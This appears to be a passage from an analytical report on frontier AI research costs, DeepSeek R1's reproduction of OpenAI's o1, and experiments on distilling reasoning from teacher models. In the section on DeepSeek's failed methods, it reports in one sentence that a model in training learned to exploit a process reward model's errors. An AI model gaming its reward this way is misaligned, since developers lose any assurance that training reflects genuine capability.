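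The $1.6 billion is the purchase price of machines that last for years, and the $5.6 million is two months' rent on a small part of them. Commentators have therefore been wrong to treat one figure as a correction of the other. SemiAnalysis also noted that DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and that they are used for trading and answering users as well as for research. The hardware estimate is therefore an upper limit on DeepSeek's research compute, which could be far lower.

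American security agencies raised a different objection in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and FBI called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek had acquired by distilling American models. How much this would add depends on what counts as the cost of the data, but the fees would probably be small. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for its Fable 5.1 model, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. Even at that price, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, less than a tenth of V3's published cost.

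Adding just one thousandth of OpenAI's 2024 research compute spending, or $5 million, to account for building the teachers would nearly double DeepSeek's figure. A company that wants to repeat what DeepSeek did can leave this cost out if the same teachers are on sale, but an estimate of what the first laboratory needed has to include it.

The agencies' evidence applies to the $5.6 million figure less well than their wording suggests. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 months before Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 came out, yet the agencies list both of these later models as sources for them. Data from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 could have gone only into later versions of V3 and R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available in time.

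### Newer figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's accounts are a second source on spending near the frontier. Epoch AI based the following comparison on press reports of the company's projections in December 2025 and on the two Chinese prospectuses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
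| Computing to serve customers | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| All expenses | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute as share of expenses | 42% | 45% | 59% |

At an annual rate, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. The followers spent at least as large a share of their budgets on it, but partly because they had few customers to serve, so these shares are a poor measure of how much research they had to do.

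Epoch AI's two compute figures for Anthropic in 2025 add up to $6.8 billion. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which became public in October 2026, allows a check on that total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.3 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and Sacra gives $4.4 billion for the first nine months, so the third quarter cost about $2 billion. To reach Epoch AI's total, the fourth quarter would have had to cost $2.4 billion, which fits the trend. The total is believable, but the check does not confirm how much of it went to research. Epoch AI derived the $2.7 billion for customers from a reported profit margin and describes its Anthropic estimates as somewhat speculative.

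Spending then grew quickly. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion. Sacra puts the third quarter at $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure together. Both figures include the cost of serving customers, so they are not research budgets, and neither separates out a final training run. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that the filing does not report how many tokens Anthropic's models processed for customers. Outsiders could use that number to at least estimate the cost of serving customers and subtract it.

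Because prices change, spending is a poor guide to the amount of computing. Strauss and O'Reilly found that Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, and that the third quarter included $5 billion of short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. If the short-term capacity cost twice as much per unit, and the second quarter had none of it, the amount of computing rose only about 32%. Anthropic is also moving from cloud services to leasing equipment directly, which it treats more like an investment. Any comparison of its future accounts with those of a company that rents everything, as MiniMax does, will have to allow for this difference.

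According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In 2024, the year Epoch AI's 9.6% share describes, it spent $6.8 billion on compute for research and customers, about a seventh as much. If the share has since risen to 20%, it is now close to MiniMax's in 2025, and most of the bias in the back-calculation disappears. If it has fallen to 5%, the same final-run cost implies about twice as much research compute as it would at 9.6%.

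### Experiments are not the same as discovery

Much of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final training runs probably paid for work that a laboratory would need to do even if it already knew all of OpenAI's methods. This work includes producing synthetic data and doing "derisking runs", which check on a smaller scale that the planned set-up works on a developer's own data and machines. The cost of discovering the methods was therefore probably well below $4.5 billion.

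The followers' accounts suggest one way to separate spending on routine development from spending on the search for new methods. For each dollar of final runs, MiniMax spent about $3.40 on other research compute, Z.ai $7.10 and OpenAI $9.40. If the followers' spending was all routine, OpenAI spent $2.9 billion beyond the routine amount by MiniMax's ratio, or $1.1 billion by Z.ai's. But followers also try out ideas of their own, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. If MiniMax and Z.ai did too, some of their spending was not routine, and the subtraction understates what OpenAI spent on looking for new methods. The subtraction would overstate that amount if OpenAI spent more on routine work than they did, for instance on models it never released.

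Spending on research compute in 2024 does not include the full cost of discovery. OpenAI's 2024 models used methods that it and others had developed earlier, including Google's Transformer. Researchers' salaries are a separate expense. Part of the leader's spending on final training runs may also be a cost of discovery, because a method that works in small experiments can fail at full size, and the first laboratory to try it at that size must pay for the run to find out.

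## Reproductions of known results: case histories and a test with hints

Some followers have described what they tried while reproducing a known result. These case histories are better evidence of what a follower had to learn from its experiments than company accounts, which show only how much it spent on them. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model.

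### What OpenAI disclosed and what outsiders guessed

A reasoning model works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. OpenAI announced one such model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) and attributed its skill to large-scale reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not disclose how it scored the model's attempts during training, which problems it trained on or how much compute it used. It also hid o1's chains of thought from users, apart from a few samples and automatic summaries, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

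Outsiders immediately started guessing how o1 worked. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, an early post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert wrote that he thought OpenAI had trained o1 with a process reward model, a second model that scores every step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. He also thought that o1 searched while it answered, writing several candidates for the next step, rating them and continuing from the best. One reason was that OpenAI charged as much per token for o1 as Anthropic did for its large model Claude 3 Opus, although Lambert thought o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o. The others were that OpenAI's chart seemed to show that it could set the amount of computing per answer, and that the sample chains of thought went back over earlier steps. An OpenAI employee had called o1 a model and not a system, which counted against the idea of search, but Lambert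 suspected that this description was incomplete. He expected o1 to be harder to reproduce openly than ChatGPT had been.

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University also began with search. Its first method explored branching solution paths and turned them, including the wrong turns, into training text (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *O1 Replication Journey*). By 22 November the team had a much simpler method, fine-tuning a 72-billion-weight model on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from o1. The resulting model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, one more than o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1. The team added that other replication projects were widely using distillation without disclosing it. A replication that matches o1's scores may therefore provide no information about how OpenAI trained o1.

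As late as December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues) laid out a four-part roadmap to o1. One part was search, which the paper described as crucial in both training and answering. It also recommended rewards for intermediate steps.

Lambert had changed his mind by then. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, on 4 December, he argued that OpenAI could have built o1 with reinforcement learning on final answers alone. He started from the computer scientist Sasha Rush's list of four "suspects" (guessing and checking, process rewards, search, and learning to correct mistakes) and dropped process rewards and search. He had some evidence from Ai2, which had trained its Tülu 3 model with rewards for correct answers. When the team ran this training much longer than was useful, the model began to interrupt itself to check its work, as o1 did.

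### How DeepSeek trained R1, and what failed

DeepSeek's fullest account of its method is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the long version of its *Nature* paper. Training began with the base model of DeepSeek-V3. At each step the model received 32 problems, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests. An algorithm called GRPO then used these rewards to calculate an "advantage" for each attempt:

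advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group is the 16 attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the 16 are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

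A small additional rule rewarded the correct format, but DeepSeek gave this preliminary model, R1-Zero, no worked examples of reasoning and no grades for individual steps. After 10,400 steps, its score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought had become much longer. DeepSeek then used cleaned-up outputs of R1-Zero, more fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning to produce R1, which is easier to read and better at general tasks.

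DeepSeek also tried the two ideas that had dominated outsiders' guesses, process reward models and tree search, and neither worked. Process reward models were difficult to use because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. The model in training also learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model would have taken more computing. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can. When DeepSeek limited the branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on another model to estimate how promising a half-finished answer was, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough one. Guo and colleagues caution that these failures do not prove either approach unworkable.

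Reinforcement learning, the method that eventually worked, failed at first. DeepSeek tried it on two small base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked only when DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion weights and more.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives a likely reason in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, none earns a reward and the model learns nothing from it. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, which was R1-Zero's starting score on the AIME, will get at least one of 16 attempts right on 1 − 0.844¹⁶, or 93%, of such problems. With a 1% chance per attempt, the figure is only 15%. These percentages are illustrative, since real problems vary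 in difficulty, but a weak base model can make a good method look useless in this way.

The search model assumed that a pilot always shows correctly whether a method works, and DeepSeek's small models broke that assumption. Suppose instead that a pilot misses a working method half the time. If pioneers try each method once, the expected pilot cost per success rises from $572 million to:

(0.15 × 10.5 + 0.85 × 20) × $10M / 0.15 ≈ $1.24 billion

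A follower with a list of five would need eight pilots on average instead of three, assuming it can simply repeat them. It would at least know that the list was worth going through again. It is unclear whether DeepSeek reasoned this way, because Guo and colleagues do not say when they ran the small trials or why they persisted.

### What R1 reveals about o1

R1 shows that applying reinforcement learning on checkable answers to a base model as strong as V3 is enough to reach o1's level on several reasoning tests. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own testing. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were new when DeepSeek tested the models, R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average and o1 solved 12.0.

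OpenAI may have used a different method from DeepSeek's. It has confirmed using reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but R1 does not show what else OpenAI did. OpenAI had published a well-known paper on process rewards before o1 and had far more compute than DeepSeek, so it may have succeeded where DeepSeek failed. Even in his revised guess, Lambert thought OpenAI could have used process rewards to create its first training examples. DeepSeek tried the methods outsiders had guessed and could not make them work, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those guesses were wrong about o1.

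R1 is even weaker evidence about how OpenAI developed o1. Lambert traces o1 to Q*, an OpenAI project that leaked in November 2023, ten months before o1 was announced. If he is right, OpenAI was working on the problem for at least those ten months, and DeepSeek's recipe doesn't show what OpenAI tried.

The recipe does not fully describe even DeepSeek's own path. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs that path as a graph from the published paper, so the only abandoned attempts it includes are the two that DeepSeek chose to describe. Under the search model, a list of four candidates, such as Rush's, takes 2.5 trials on average, and DeepSeek reports two failures and one success. This agreement means little, since a laboratory can combine candidates and may not report every trial. But Rush's list is short, which does show how far o1 had narrowed the search for everyone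 else.

The tenfold gap between Epoch AI's compute estimates for R1 and o1 also provides almost no evidence about whether DeepSeek used less compute than OpenAI to teach its model to reason. The o1 estimate assumes little post-training, so the gap is between the base models, V3 and GPT-4o. The stages that turned V3's base model into R1 took only about 5% of the combined chip-hours. If o1 had needed ten times as much of this training as R1 did, Epoch AI's figure for o1 would have been only about 5% higher.

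### Copying or parallel discovery?

R1 may not be purely a reproduction, because DeepSeek may have been heading toward the same approach before o1 appeared. Early in 2024 it had published GRPO, which needs fewer computing resources than the standard algorithm because it does without a second model about as large as the one being trained. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* traces the stated motive for R1 to the group's own earlier work, which had relied on supervised data that was slow to collect. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute, the computing a model uses to produce an answer.

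Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 strengthens this reading. Moonshot published it in the same month as R1 and reported a score of 77.5% on the AIME. Like R1's, its recipe used neither tree search nor process reward models. Two companies arrived at much the same simple method at almost the same time, which suggests that a good laboratory with a strong base model could find it without a long search. But both had seen OpenAI's announcement, with its chart of accuracy rising as reinforcement learning continued. Moonshot remarked that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. One thing that had changed by January 2025 was that laboratories knew somebody had made it work.

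Guo and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, to make sure that its training data contained no reasoning by o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned in the usual way. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on o1's outputs, although 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%. The description of the experiment could mean that DeepSeek ran it before o1's release on 12 September, or only that the base model was older than o1. If DeepSeek ran it before the release, it had the method working on a small scale before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1.

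DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled them, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately add such data in the last phase of pretraining. These answers could have helped V3 guess correctly more often, which would have made the reinforcement learning more productive. In that case, some of OpenAI's work reached R1 through the base model, even if DeepSeek developed the reasoning method entirely on its own.

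Epoch AI passes on a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Two weeks is too short for a search from scratch. If the report is true, Anthropic either already had most of the parts or found the method easy once it knew what to aim for.

R1 most likely drew on both DeepSeek's own work and the example of o1. DeepSeek already had the algorithm and was building a strong base model, and it learned from o1 that long chains of thought were worth a serious investment. If so, R1's recipe is a fair guide to what it takes to train a reasoning model from that starting point, but it greatly understates what it took to learn that the investment would be worthwhile.

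### AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3

The reproduction of AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner case in one respect, because the followers could hardly have trained on the leader's outputs. AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. It won the 2020 round of CASP, a contest for such predictions, but DeepMind did not publish the method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted structures directly from sets of related sequences, that it used attention (the Transformer's central mechanism), and that its last part treated rotated copies of a molecule consistently. The team did not know the exact architecture, the error measures used in training or the other training techniques.

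RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. On the proteins from the 2020 contest, it scored an average of 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, on a measure where 100% is a perfect match with the real structure. Epoch AI read these figures from a chart. Knowing that the problem could be solved, and having a rough outline of the design, was evidently enough for a small team to get most of the way in about seven months. The ten-point gap may be due to details that DeepMind withheld, but DeepMind also had more people and money. Because RoseTTAFold is a weaker system, its cost is not a direct estimate of the cost of AlphaFold 2.

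RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 or about twice as much, depending on how its software used the chips. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for RoseTTAFold, compared with 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold estimate is based on 64 V100 chips running for four weeks at 30% of peak speed. It implies a peak of about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for each chip, which is the V100's speed without its special units for multiplying matrices. With those units, the peak is about 1.25 × 10¹⁴, and the same calculation gives 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

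GPT-3 is an older case in which the leader published the method. OpenAI described the model's design and data in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Meta released OPT-175B, an open model of the same size built to match GPT-3, two years later. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-class models for the research organization Rethink Priorities in 2022, concluded that lack of compute had held other developers back the most, followed by a lack of expertise. Developers needed both even with a published recipe. The delay before a follower appears therefore also reflects money and skill, so it does not measure how hard the method was to discover.

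### A controlled test: AI agents with and without hints

None of these cases shows how long the follower would have taken without the leader's example. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that compares attempts with and without information about the solution, using AI agents in place of human researchers. Each agent is a language model inside a program that lets it write code, run it and try again.

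The test with hints is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants train a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on eight H100 chips until its prediction error falls to a fixed level. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three over 21 records, all with public code. Some of the improvements have also proved useful in much larger models, notably Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights.

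Each of the 19 tasks gives the agent the code of one record and asks it to reach the speed of the next. (Zhao and colleagues left out one record that came only from a software upgrade.) The agent gets either no hint or one or more of three descriptions of the change that produced the next record: pseudocode, meaning an outline of the program in near-code form; a description in plain text; or a short imitation of a research paper. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

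share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record time)

If the old record took 10 minutes and the next one 8, an agent that gets down to 9.2 minutes has recovered 40% of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five search procedures, which differ in how the agent chooses which version of its code to work on next. They ran every combination three times, for 6,840 runs of up to 20 hours each.

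Without hints, no combination of model and search procedure recovered more than 20% on average. For runs with hints, the table gives the lowest and highest averages across the five search procedures.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Text description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
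| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Knowing the solution helped less than one might expect. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered at least twice as much of the speed-up as any agent did without hints, but still less than half of it. The short paper, which is the hint most like an open recipe, barely raised o3-mini above agents with no hint. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and produced code that did not run. It did much better with all three hints.

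In a further test, o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human code, it had recovered about 60% of the second. The main results therefore depend on giving every agent a complete, working version of the previous best method, while an outsider trying to copy o1 had nothing comparable.

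These percentages are weak evidence of how much a human laboratory saves by following. Every agent had the same budget, so the experiment measures how far a hint takes an agent on that budget. The bias in follower recipes depends on how large a budget an agent would need to get equally far without the hint, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure. They also did not test the value of an existence proof, which would require telling some agents that a faster version existed and leaving others unsure.

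Many of the failures were also programming failures. Engineers at DeepSeek or Anthropic would seldom fail to turn pseudocode into a working program, so a correct hint is probably worth more to them than it was to these agents. On the other hand, the hints in the experiment were better than those a real follower gets. The researchers had checked them, and each described exactly the change needed, whereas the public clues about o1 led several capable teams to try tree search. The tasks were also unusually convenient, with a tiny model, one measure of success and a result within an hour. A method for training a frontier model can take weeks to test and may, like DeepSeek's, fail on small models before it works on large ones.

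The agents are out of date, since all four models come from early 2025. Later models would probably score higher, but it is hard to predict whether hints would help them more or less. An agent that makes fewer programming errors can make better use of a hint, but it can also find more of the improvements without one. It may also remember them, because the records and their code are public, and Zhao and colleagues warn that models may have seen the solutions in training. An agent that remembers a solution does well without a hint, so the experiment would understate how much the hint would help someone who has never seen the solution.

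## Experiments on training with another model's outputs

The hints in the speedrunning experiment described a method. A teacher model's outputs are instead worked examples of the result, and a student model can learn from them even if nobody on the follower's team knows how to build the teacher. Researchers can measure this help fairly directly by training the same student with and without a teacher.

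### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Distillation in the original sense uses the teacher's full output probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability T to every token in its vocabulary, and the student gives a probability S. Training shrinks the gap between them:

gap = Σ T × log(T / S)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. After the words "She moved to France and settled in", a teacher might give Paris 60% and Lyon 15%. The student learns both probabilities from this one position, while ordinary text would contain only the city the writer chose.

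In most of what developers now call distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns from the text by supervised fine-tuning. The text may include a reasoning trace, the chain of thought that leads to the answer. This method is simpler because the developer doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher grades them token by token. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a common version. The teacher reads each finished attempt in a single pass and returns the probability it would have given to each token that the student wrote. Training then uses the difference as an advantage:

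advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 in natural logarithms, and training makes that token less likely. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, all the tokens in an attempt shared one advantage, which depended mainly on the final answer. On-policy distillation provides far more information per attempt. It also trains the student on the kind of text it writes itself, including its mistakes.

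Through a closed interface, a follower can usually train only on text, often without the full reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that the makers of the strongest models show users the final answer but hide the reasoning or condense it into a summary. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), an open recipe, collects the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at every position and uses teachers that split text into tokens exactly as the student does. A follower can meet these conditions with an open-weight teacher or one of its own models. It can still ask a closed model to mark the student's attempts, but that yields one judgment per attempt instead of one per token.

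Ma and colleagues trained one student from the same set of teachers in two ways. Fine-tuning on the teachers' text closed 82% of the gap between student and teachers, and on-policy distillation closed 94%. This suggests that a follower limited to text keeps most of the benefit, at least if it can see the full reasoning.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early attempts to catch up by imitation were disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training open models on the outputs of proprietary ones improved their style and instruction following, but the models still fell short on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these shortcomings. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model, because imitation could not make up for a weak one.

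Later work overturned the finding about problem solving. By 2025, student models were making large gains in mathematics and programming by training on other models' outputs. They started from stronger base models than the 2023 students had, and trained on long reasoning traces.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) separates these two changes by training one model, Llama-3.2-3B, on different kinds of text. The tests are GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, which has harder competition problems.

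| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, training on traces raised the score at least fifteenfold over training on questions and answers alone, but on MATH it added only one to five points. Part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning how to format an answer. The untrained model scored below 1% on these school problems, which suggests that it often failed to present an answer in the expected form, something it could learn from almost any worked example.

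Hiding a model's reasoning traces reduces what a follower can learn from it, but the follower can partly replace them. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) collected final answers from GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed model that does not show its reasoning, and had another model write reasoning to fit them. A student trained on the answers and the reconstructed reasoning beat one trained on the answers alone by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 points on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The whole gain came from the second model's reasoning, so the follower needed only final answers from the closed teacher.

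### DeepSeek's experiments with R1 as a teacher

DeepSeek tested distillation on a larger scale when it released R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it fine-tuned six open models, four from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family, on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It did no reinforcement learning on them. DeepSeek used sampled text, although Epoch AI describes the experiment as training on R1's full probabilities. Any developer that could see R1's reasoning could therefore have done the same.

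The table shows the Qwen students by number of weights, with R1 and GPT-4o for comparison. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
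| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored far below it on science. These scores alone do not show how much the teacher contributed, because the students might have done as well by learning from their own attempts. To check this, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems.

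| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on all four tests, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Distillation was probably also much cheaper for the student's developer. If each step of reinforcement learning used 512 attempts, as in R1-Zero's training, the model trained that way generated more than five million attempts, while the distilled student learned from 800,000 finished examples. This comparison excludes the cost of developing R1, which was needed to produce those examples.

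The result also depends on the base model. R1-Zero, which started from the much larger V3, reached 77.9% on the same AIME with reinforcement learning alone. A teacher seems to matter most for a small model that cannot develop good reasoning without one.

DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion. It called distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond human intelligence might take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The experiment can't support a claim that broad, though none of the six students matched R1 on any reported test. DeepSeek also expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve the students substantially.

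### The strongest teacher is often not the best

After choosing a teacher model, a catch-up developer still has to choose the questions and decide how to use the answers. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on these choices. Each time, they changed one step, such as the source of the questions, generated 31,600 examples and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then measured the fine-tuned model on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science, and held back four more tests until they had settled the recipe.

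Some results were unexpected. Removing answers that looked wrong did not help significantly. Collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as finding more questions, which made it easy to enlarge the dataset. The source of the questions mattered a great deal. For programming, the gap between the best and worst sources was 17 points.

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 is larger and stronger on several of the tests, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench. When the training questions were in mathematics, QwQ-32B's students averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for R1's. Its students also led by 1.9 points when the questions were in programming.

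The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples with answers from QwQ-32B. The 7-billion-weight model trained on it averaged 55.3 across twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's student of the same size. The two students started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a student's performance evidently depends on more than its teacher's ability.

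This extra work also takes compute. A thousand experiments with 31,600 examples each add up to about 32 million examples, or 26 times the final dataset. If the examples were of similar length and each run went through them the same number of times, the experiments took far more training compute than the final run. A follower can thus train on another model's reasoning and still use most of its compute for research.

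*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) carried the approach further. Ai2 pretrained a 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion tokens and later fine-tuned it on about 2.25 million examples, many of them from OpenThoughts3. The reasoning in the examples came mainly from QwQ-32B and R1. Ai2 then used preference tuning, in which the model learns to favor the better of two answers, followed by reinforcement learning. It later extended the reinforcement learning to make Olmo 3.1.

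| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 68.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 86.4% |

After the first stage, Ai2 tried more fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B, which was then ahead of Olmo on most tests. This made Olmo worse, which Ettinger and colleagues took as a sign of "saturation on learning from imitation". Olmo could still learn from the same traces when Ai2 paired them with worse answers from a tiny Qwen3 model and trained Olmo to prefer the better ones.

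Other experiments also found that a stronger teacher can be worse. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral got better pretraining results with its Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher than with the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, although a newer Medium model did help in post-training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that even teachers weaker than the student can help in pretraining. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers had comparable accuracy, but the one that wrote shorter reasoning produced weaker students.

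One likely explanation is that a student learns best from text that resembles its own. In *TraceForge*, a small Qwen student scored 21 and 35 points higher on two programming tests when trained on traces imitating the style of its own model family than when trained on traces from Qwen3.8-Max, the family's strongest model. The paper advertises a service that supplies such traces, so its developers have an interest in the result, but the result agrees with those of the other experiments.

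A developer can therefore gain a lot from distillation without access to any frontier model. If a recipe names only a mid-sized open model as its teacher, distillation may still have helped nearly as much as it would have with the best closed model.

### Distillation from a developer's own models

Many recent recipes use distillation to combine skills that the developer has trained separately. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a developer fine-tunes one model, makes several copies, and trains each copy by reinforcement learning in a single field, such as mathematics or programming. The original model then writes attempts in all the fields, and the copy trained in each field grades the attempts in that field.

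The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an early, large-scale use of the method by the Chinese company Xiaomi. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers adopted it. DeepSeek-V4 learned from the full probabilities of more than ten teachers, according to *UI-MOPD* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into one model.

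Ma and colleagues tested whether a stronger outside model could replace one of the specialists. Their student was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the replacement was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is much larger and better at mathematics.

| Mathematics teacher | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | 45.4% | 54.5% |
| The student's own specialist | 51.5% | 65.3% |
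| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 45.6% | 51.6% |

With the stronger outside teacher, the student gained nothing on one test and got worse on the other. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and both scores fell below 1%. Ma and colleagues attribute both failures to the distance between the models. At the start, the gap between the student's probabilities and the outside teacher's was almost five times the gap between the student's and its specialist's.

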